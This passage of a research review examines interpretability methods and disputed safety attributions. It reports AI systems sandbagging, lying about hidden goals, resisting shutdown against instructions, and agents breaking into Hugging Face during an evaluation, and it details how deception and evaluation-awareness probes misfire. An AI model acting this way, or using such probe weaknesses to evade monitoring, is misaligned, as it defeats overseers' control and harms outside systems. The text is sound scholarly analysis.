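| Direction | Error in predicting the birth year | Error after the interchange |
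|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe was the most accurate, but its direction was useless for changing the prediction. Intervening along it gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The ordinary direction was almost perpendicular to the DAS direction, at 85 degrees, while the ridge direction was 26 degrees from it.

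Emneby and colleagues explain the difference with the weight that a probe gives to each principal component, one of a set of uncorrelated directions that together account for all the variation in the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is 0 for the ordinary probe. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.6 with the birth year, while a second has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.4 and 10, so its direction points almost entirely along the second component, which hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.39 and 0.01. A covariance as small as 0.001 can easily arise by chance. Even if it is real, copying a component that hardly varies between people barely changes the activations.

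Testing the probes on new people would have revealed the problem in Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 and the ridge probe's only from 0.27 to 0.28. In a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a simulated process, the ordinary probe's error on held-out sequences was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but steering with the ordinary probe had almost no effect on the output, so testing on new data would not have revealed the problem.

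The researchers chose the ridge penalty that gave the lowest intervention error and reported that error on the same data, so the reported ridge error may be somewhat too low. They also studied only one large language model, and even the best direction left about half of the error. DAS found a better direction in the same layer, so an inert probe direction doesn't show that the model lacks a usable variable for birth year.

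Even if intervening on a direction changes the model's output as expected, the direction may not represent the concept it is named after. People born in the 1980s mostly became famous later than people born in the 1920s, so a direction that represents when a person was famous would also change the predicted birth decade. Interchange interventions using people who became famous unusually young or old could distinguish a birth direction from a fame direction.

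### Directions that work only under intervention

An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way, when a direction changes the output as predicted but plays no part in ordinary runs. For example, switching on the film classifier's unit u without w creates a state that no training review produces. The classifier's response to that state may be weak evidence of how it handles reviews.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output. The output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Unit 1 equals x but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is always 0, but changing it would change the output. Unit 3 equals x and produces the output.

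For a base of x = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For a source of x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. A researcher makes an interchange along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The source exceeds the base by 4 on unit 1 and matches it on unit 2, and the interchange splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each unit. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched unit 3. But unit 3 has not changed, and units 1 and 2 do not affect the output in ordinary runs.

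Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first removes the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeats the patch. In this example, only unit 2 remains, and the patch does nothing because unit 2 is 0 in both runs. The second compares how much the ignored and remaining parts vary across ordinary inputs. Unit 2 never varies, which is why Makelov and colleagues call this kind of pathway dormant.

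According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so such a part doesn't make an explanation wrong. In the three-unit network, for example, the activations vary along a direction that combines units 1 and 3 equally, and an interchange along it gives (5, 0, 5), the source's own activations. Half of that direction is disconnected from the output, but removing that half leaves the effect unchanged, so the direction passes the first check.

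*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports a second argument from the reply, that the disputed directions still let researchers predict and control the model. That is enough if the goal is control, but it doesn't show that the direction produces the model's ordinary behaviour, because deleting units 1 and 2 in the example would leave every ordinary output unchanged.

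A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search (DAS), which patches a learned direction, had a median score two to three times that of patching the whole state containing that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole state moves the answer by 5 and patching one direction moves it by 9, patching everything else must move it by about −4. The direction may therefore have a larger effect because it leaves out an opposing influence, not because it isolates the concept more cleanly.

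Tanyel and Ayvaz also showed that the usual DAS training objective was largely responsible for these oversized effects, because it keeps rewarding larger ones. In a small language model that read film reviews, the direction DAS learned just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When they changed the objective to target the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across the models they tested. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole-state patch as a reference, since that patch involves no training.

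### How flexible the search may be

When researchers interchange activations along a direction, they assume that the model stores a variable along a straight line in activation space. To find variables stored in other ways, they first transform the activations with a reversible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the transformed numbers and then reverse the transformation. A more flexible map can find variables stored in more ways, but it can also perform more of the computation that researchers are trying to find in the model.

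*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that produce it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. The first condition explains much of the result, because it lets a sufficiently flexible map identify the two inputs used in an intervention from their activations, work out the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to whatever makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

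In their experiments, alignment succeeded even when the network could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" (the answer is "Juana"). The algorithm identified the repeated name and chose the other one. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, which a test set with the same names could not reveal.

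Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting maps to linear functions when there is reason to believe the model stores the concept linearly. In their experiments, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability to do the task during training. Without a reason to assume linear storage, they see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. It describes a map trained on Pythia-1b under the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. One direction in the model distinguished "man" from "woman", and another controlled the choice between "is" and "are". The map combined the two into a single coordinate. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman to a sentence about a man turned the gender difference into a shift along the verb direction, which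 made "are" more likely. The three-unit network has a similar problem, but here both directions may be active in ordinary runs, so a check for dormant directions can miss it.

A behavioural test refutes the gender hypothesis, because the model doesn't normally write "The woman next to the counter are". It is harder to refute the hypothesis that a model uses a particular algorithm if that algorithm gives correct answers. To add 27 and 64, a person carries 1 from the ones column, but 18 + 11 involves no carry. If Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear map that often produced such changes. When they deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge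 that the model could have compensated for the loss, but the result is good evidence that it doesn't depend on those dimensions to carry.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond to the theorem differently. They are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, however contrived, because the map gives control over the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs, and a map that uses states foreign to how the network works is unlikely to do that. They think this partly justifies linear maps, but expect some models to need more complicated ones.

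In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and must say whether the shapes match if and only if the expressions match. Suppose the child succeeds and seems to use an internal variable for "the last two items are the same". If so, the child should also succeed when the experimenter replaces the faces with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails, the variable represents at most sameness within a limited domain, such as faces.

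The arrows separate "same" from "same expression". Restricting the map would not have done so, nor would it separate "opinion" from "comedy" in the film classifier, because the names in each pair use the same map and predict the same interchange results on the inputs already tested. Restricting the map guards against explanations that the search itself creates, but only new inputs can separate such names.

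### How many explanations pass

Researchers can test every candidate explanation in a tiny network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

They first enumerated every circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then listed the ways to describe each of the 85 circuits' units as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. One unit can fit several descriptions. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs can have the value 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as active, and "and" if the cut-off is 1.5.

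They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore did not determine which algorithm the network implemented or where.

As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the interchange method. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease levelled off after four gates.

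These totals count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations. The location matters for editing the network but not always for naming what it computes. The exclusive-or function also has only four possible inputs, which leaves little data for ruling out explanations. Still, a perfect interchange score was not enough to single out an explanation, even when the researchers could test every input.

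Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so the explanation a researcher finds also depends on how they search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as the one about the mango. Mahale combined settings from published software in 15,840 ways, including the method of finding the circuit, the values that replace ablated activations, the measure of success and the prompts. For 7,561 combinations, the search produced a circuit that passed its threshold. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers it mostly used and how many components it involved.

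Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour was in many components of the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it was in a few components of the late layers. When all combinations used the same measure of success, two still gave different statements 59.4% of the time.

Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared the layers used by circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore found something about the model, but two competent analysts could still reach contradictory conclusions about it. The threshold also rejected far more circuits under some measures of success than others, so just over half of the remaining results used a single measure. Mahale studied one model and one task,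 and whether larger models give more stable results is untested.

These statements locate a behaviour in the model, so agreement on the layers would not settle which concept is involved. In the usual version of these sentences, the recipient of the object is also the only person whose name appears once. A circuit that finds the recipient and a circuit that finds the unrepeated name therefore give the same answer on every such sentence, and swapping activations between those sentences can't distinguish them. A sentence that mentions Juana twice before Kristi gives her the mango would distinguish them.

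## Disputed attributions in safety evaluations

Developers and regulators may act on reports that a model deceives people, recognises tests or resists shutdown. For each attribution, researchers have found another feature that coincided with the reported one in the original evidence. A fourth attribution is about why a group of AI agents broke into a company's systems, and it concerns a single event instead of a dataset.

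### What deception probes detect

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on the instruction pairs described earlier and another on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to lie or to be honest. The instruction-pair probe recognised deception in much more elaborate settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROCs on such data exceeded 0.96. Its training sentences were simple facts unrelated to trading or safety tests, so the probe had probably learned something fairly general.

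In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether two probes were detecting deception. They collected replies that resemble deception but mislead nobody, ran both probes on them, and counted each probe's false positives.

| Honest replies | Flagged by the instruction-pair probe | Flagged by the role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic statements | 87–100% | 87–100% |
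| A game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| An actor reciting a character's lie | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A medieval farmer stating his beliefs | 4% | 96% |
| An alien describing the Earth | Under 36% | Under 36% |
| Paraphrases and translations of a lie | Under 36% | Under 36% |

The differences between rows are more informative than the high rates, since a probe that flagged every unusual reply would also do badly on sarcasm. Recitals and translations both reproduce a lie, but only recitals set off the probes, so the presence of a lie in the text isn't enough to trigger them. The model speaks as the liar in a recital but not in a translation. The rate for the alien may be low simply because its replies are true. In the published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country. Two probes with the same name can detect different things, since their rates on the same farmer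 replies differ by 92 percentage points.

These tests contain no real lies, so they can't show whether a lie would have scored higher. A false-alarm rate also depends on the threshold. Gupta and colleagues scored whole replies, although the instruction-pair probe was trained on sentences without their last five tokens. They also warn that the results may not hold for other probes. However, they report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes can detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself. The two groups therefore agree that the weakness exists, but it is still unclear how much of the original success it explains.

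### Role play and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues examined eight published probes, using 8,916 replies from three models. The models answered factual questions either as the ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. Most of the probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt.

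To remove this coincidence, the researchers put both answers after the same character prompt. In another test, they made truth conflict with obedience. A model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The probe compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right brackets. The table gives AUROCs for truth on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

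| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The question "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including forced wrong answers (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

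In the last column, the true answer is always the disobedient one, so the two scores must add up to 1, as in the secret-bit study. A score of 0.170 for truth therefore means 0.830 for obedience. The instruction pairs may have caused this result, because they put a true sentence after an instruction to deceive, which makes each "dishonest" example also an example of disobedience. Leaving out the last five tokens would hide the disobedience only when the sentence is not yet recognisably true.

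Obedience does not explain all of the probes' results. Cundy and Gleave's probe followed obedience almost perfectly in the bracket test, yet it performed well on the character prompts, where the true answer is also the disobedient one. Cooney's probe showed the opposite pattern on another model, Gemma 4. It was nearly perfect in the bracket test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 on the character prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding features remain to be found. "Obedience" may also be too broad a name for whatever makes a probe respond to brackets.

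The tests also depend on whether a lie is defined by the character's beliefs or the assistant's. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is round, it contradicts the character's beliefs but not the assistant's, so a detector of the character's lies should flag this true answer. To check for this, the researchers described a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief. The instruction-pair probe still scored 0.747 for truth and the role-play probe 0.640. Both probes followed the truth more than the character's belief, but not reliably.

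Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. They note that its perfect score in the bracket test is unsurprising, because they built the training data to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 with character prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

### One kind of deception or several

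Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception comes in several kinds and that developers should choose a probe for the kind they fear. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds, including white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B. The standard prompts produced a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the specialised probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

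That last figure is too optimistic, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score. In a fairer test, they generated a dataset for each kind of deception, and the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16. Chance would produce about three. The probes' scores also fell into four groups. The probes for white lies, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds gave scores with correlations of at least 0.84, so the 16 names seem to describe far fewer detectable differences.

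Poor results on a new dataset could mean that deception has several forms, or that the probe learned a coincidental pattern in its training data. Scores far below 0.5 favour the second explanation, since a probe for an unrelated feature should score about 0.5. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested an ordinary linear probe on the model Mistral Small 3.1. It scored 0.84 when the model was told to convince a user of something false about itself, but only 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous. A probe trained on examples of these denials reached 0.95, so the activations contained a usable signal. If safety training rewards such denials, as it may well do, a probe that partly tracked obedience would rank them as honest, but nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

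Researchers who know that a model is deceptive can test a probe more directly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors examined models built to underperform. Probe scores were clearly raised for one model, Cedar, but in noughts and crosses they tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. For another model, Oak, the scores were no higher when it sandbagged than when the auditors supplied the password that unlocked its abilities. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a related failure, in which probes detected that a prompt called for deception but not whether the model had deceived.

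*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best separating case so far. It used two specially trained models, only one of which had a particular hidden goal. Both denied having the goal, so one was lying and the other was honest. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same form. A probe distinguished the two kinds of denial with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

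Comparing the two models rules out the topic, the role-play framing and the wording of the prompt as explanations, since these were the same for both. It leaves open whether the probe responds to the lie or to the mention of a goal that the model has learned. If the model with the goal sometimes admitted to it, the probe's response to those admissions would distinguish the two explanations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also make a narrower claim than most, because they say they detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, without claiming that the model intends to mislead.

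### Does a model recognise a test or a multiple-choice question?

If a model can tell when researchers are testing it, it may behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues looked for it in Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Their chosen probe distinguished test prompts from real use with an AUROC of 0.816. Classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its special characters scored below 0.6.

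Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four datasets designed to reveal deception, some of which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used. It classified 37% of the prompts in one dataset as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. They took this as a sign that the evaluations already look artificial to models. They also noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe responded to users' maths questions if these resembled benchmark problems.

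Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose using Llama 3.1 8B. Standard probes are trained on benchmark questions and users' casual prompts, which differ in both format and purpose. Devbunova added casually worded opening lines from a dialogue benchmark and had a language model rewrite users' prompts as benchmark questions. The table shows how often a standard probe and a probe trained on all four kinds of prompt classified prompts as "evaluation".

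| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' casual prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the casual prompts in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe was responding to layout, not formality. Answers had leaked into the multiple-choice rewrites and hidden part of the effect. Removing them raised the probe's rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

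The results for the second probe are harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying concept, but all of the "deployment" prompts, and none of the "evaluation" prompts, came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations. This was also true of the held-out data, so a probe that detected only whether a prompt came from ShareGPT could separate the two classes perfectly. The dialogue lines are another reason for doubt, because a single casual remark contains little to suggest a test. A probe that labels all of them "evaluation" may be detecting the dataset they came from. Testing the probe on prompts from a source not used in its training would help to settle this.

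The standard probe's 94.5% isn't necessarily an error either. Evaluation awareness concerns what the model takes a prompt to be, and a person who received a real request in the form of a four-option exam question might also think it was a test. The result shows that the probe can't be used to determine whether a prompt really is an evaluation, but the model may still be treating the prompt as one. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's behaviour on harmful requests written in both formats. If its behaviour doesn't change, the format signal matters little for safety, whether or not it is called evaluation awareness.

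### Matched prompts and the models' own words

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the format problem in training by using 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the direction between the two kinds of prompt separated real conversations from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

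The probe could not have learned benchmark format from those pairs, so this is better evidence than a standard probe provides. But the test prompts came from different sources, and the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers. The pairs also contrast a user with an AI, so the direction might partly represent whom the model is talking to.

Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's scores with another language model's judgments of whether each reply showed awareness of a test. The judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The prompt-level correlation between probe and judge never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models it was below the highest value from random directions. Steering towards the evaluator side still made the models mention evaluation more often. This shows that the direction can influence what a model writes, but adding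 a direction derived from the word "evaluator" might just make the model more likely to write about evaluation.

Developers now discuss evaluation awareness in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. According to Heidari and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own tests unreliable because the model so often said it was being evaluated. Such statements are more direct evidence of evaluation awareness than a probe score, because nobody has to infer the concept from activations. They still don't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test.

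To measure the effect on behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to restore it. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The most effective autoencoder features recovered up to 25%. Features connected with deception, testing or multiple-choice answers typically did best, but one labelled "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" recovered 22%. A recovery of that size is therefore not enough to show that a feature represents awareness of evaluation.

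### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on a simple task, even when the prompt told them to allow shutdown. Self-preservation was an obvious name for this behaviour. In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda pointed out that the models had also been told to finish the task, and that the prompt did not make clear which instruction came first when the two conflicted. When they told the models explicitly that shutdown took priority, much of the resistance disappeared. Gupta and colleagues accept their explanation that ambiguity and the incentive to complete the task accounted for much of the behaviour.

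Palisade's researchers, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, responded with experiments on more models and prompts. They reported that some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Resistance varied with how clear the instruction was and how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally carries more authority than a user's message. Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't explain the most resistant models well. But the title of the paper's 2026 version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, points to unfinished work rather than a wish to survive as the cause.

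Shutting a model down halfway through a task both threatens the model and leaves the task unfinished. The table shows what three simple explanations predict in situations that distinguish between them.

| Situation | Self-preservation | Drive to finish the task | Unclear priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during a task, conflicting instructions | Resists | Resists | May resist |
| Shutdown during a task, clear priority for shutdown | Resists | Resists | Allows it |
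| Shutdown after the task is complete | Resists | Allows it | Allows it |
| Cancellation of the task, with the model left running | Allows it | Resists | May resist |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's change moves a model from the first row to the second. If the model then allows shutdown, that is evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions. A weaker survival drive, or a weak drive to finish the task, could still exist but affect behaviour only when the instructions leave room for it. Palisade's 97% result also belongs in the second row, so it can't distinguish self-preservation from determination to finish the task.

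Researchers can test whether a model resists shutdown because of a drive to finish its task or because of self-preservation. If the model allows shutdown once its task is complete but resists when someone cancels the task, "drive to finish" fits and "self-preservation" doesn't. If it accepts cancellation but resists shutdown after completing the task, the result would favour self-preservation. A model could still resist shutdown in order to do later tasks, so researchers would also have to vary whether it expects any.

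Prompts that evoke self-preservation provide weaker evidence. If a model resists more after reading that it will never run again, it may value its survival, or it may be continuing a familiar story about a machine that does. Describing the same consequences without the dramatic language would help separate these explanations.

### The motive behind a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

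An agent interested only in the scorer and an agent looking for answers could both open the same files, so a record of the intrusion alone may fit either motive. The agent's behavior once it had the chance to take the answers is more informative. Suppose that 90% of agents interested only in the scorer would leave the answers alone, compared with 20% of agents looking for answers. Leaving them alone would then be 4.5 times as likely if the agent was interested only in the scorer. If the two motives had seemed equally probable beforehand, the probability of that motive would rise to 82%. This calculation applies only if the agent knew the answers were there, because an agent that never found them would leave them alone under either motive.

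The agents' written reasoning and messages are evidence of their motives, but they may not settle the matter. If an agent writes a plan to study the scorer before it has found any answers, that plan is good evidence of its motive. An explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence, because the agent may be justifying what it has already done. Messages between agents are also harder to interpret, because agents may repeat a shared plan without having reached it independently.

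Investigators could also rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment. In one version, they would give the agents full documentation of the scorer but keep the answers hidden. Agents that wanted only to understand the scorer should have little reason to look further, while agents that wanted the answers would keep looking. In another version, investigators would make the answers freely available but leave the scorer undocumented. If the agents ignored the answers and investigated the scorer, that would support METR's reading.

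Even a clear result might not rule out a broader motive. An agent that wants a high score has reason both to study the scorer and to take answers, and it may do whichever looks easier. "Wanted to understand the scorer" would then correctly describe its immediate aim but poorly predict what it would do when answers were easier to reach. Offering the agent documentation that raises scores without explaining the scorer would help to distinguish curiosity from the pursuit of a score.

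### Three kinds of claim about misalignment

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three kinds of claim they are making:

- A behavioural claim says how often a model did something in a given setting, according to a given method of scoring.
- A functional claim says that the behaviour reliably causes some harm in realistic conditions. If the harm is that people come to believe something false, the evidence should normally include people.
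- A causal claim says why the behaviour happens, and needs both an intervention and tests of other explanations.

A researcher can establish a causal claim without first showing harm, so the three kinds of claim don't have to be established in order. The 97% result from the shutdown experiments supports a behavioural claim about particular models and prompts. "The model acted out of self-preservation" is a causal claim, and supporting it requires the comparisons in the shutdown table.

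Claims about a model's behaviour can be less well supported than they seem. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench and found that 27 of its 150 scenarios left out a fact without which the model could not know it was deceiving anyone. In one, a client asks an associate to give the tax authority a certificate for a charitable donation. The judge is told that the client made no donation, but the model is not.

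They found similar problems in work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they scored the same replies with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the proportion judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and the judge classified 5.88% of its coherent replies as misaligned. A similar rate after training on insecure code would not show that the insecurity of the code caused it.

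Evidence can meet the demanding standard for causal claims without settling which concept the cause represents. For example, it can show that a direction controls refusals but leave open whether the direction represents harm or alarming topics. The requirement to test alternatives helps here, and the paper's checklist asks researchers to write down two to five of them in advance. This would have led them to test for sarcasm and recital, which are easy to think of, but probably not for the response to brackets.

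Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, research on AI scheming resembles the ape-language research of the 1970s, which relied on anecdotes and attributed human traits too readily. In a famous example from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers thought she had invented a name for the animal, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Her response to a swan on dry land, unlike further responses to swans on lakes, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

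The comparison is fair to reports that rest on a few striking transcripts, but less so to the later shutdown experiments, which varied the prompts systematically, or to the two models that made the same denial. AI researchers can also rerun a model thousands of times with one sentence changed, which nobody could do with Washoe. Gupta and colleagues do not want to abandon words such as "deception". They accept that such words help people notice and communicate risks, but ask each study to define what counts as an example.

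### When the name makes no difference to the risk

Others argue that a dangerous behaviour matters whatever it is called. Von Klinski and colleagues make this argument about role play, since the user receives the same false information whether the model was lying or playing a character. Some advocates of precaution add that demands for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify actions such as monitoring and incident reports, as long as nobody describes the evidence as strong.

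A simple calculation shows when the name can be ignored. Let q be the probability that the more alarming name is correct. An action prevents an amount of harm b₁ if that name is correct and b₂ if the rival is. Its expected benefit is

q b₁ + (1 − q) b₂

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, q drops out. This happens, for example, when a publisher wants to remove every false statement, whether or not it was role-played.

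Shutdown resistance is different because the better safeguard can depend on the cause. Suppose clearer instructions prevent 10 units of harm if the cause is ambiguity, but only 2 if it is self-preservation. If q is the probability that the cause is self-preservation, the expected benefit of clearer instructions is 9.2 units when q is 0.1 and 2.8 when q is 0.9. Suppose also that a shutdown control the model cannot reach has a net benefit of 7 units whatever the cause. The control is then the better choice if q is above 0.375, so a developer who can adopt only one of the two has to judge how likely self-preservation is.

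The opposing view also assumes that everyone agrees on which behaviour is dangerous. Suppose that in 1,000 replies a model tells one harmful lie and makes 20 sarcastic jokes. A probe that catches the lie but also flags 90% of the jokes raises 18 false alarms and one correct one. Even an operator who doesn't care about the model's intentions needs a detector that separates lies from jokes.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents needed to be contained, and a working barrier would have stopped them, whatever their motive. But a developer who hopes to prevent a repeat by documenting the scorer is assuming that METR's interpretation is correct, because documentation gives an agent that wants the answers no reason to stop looking for them.
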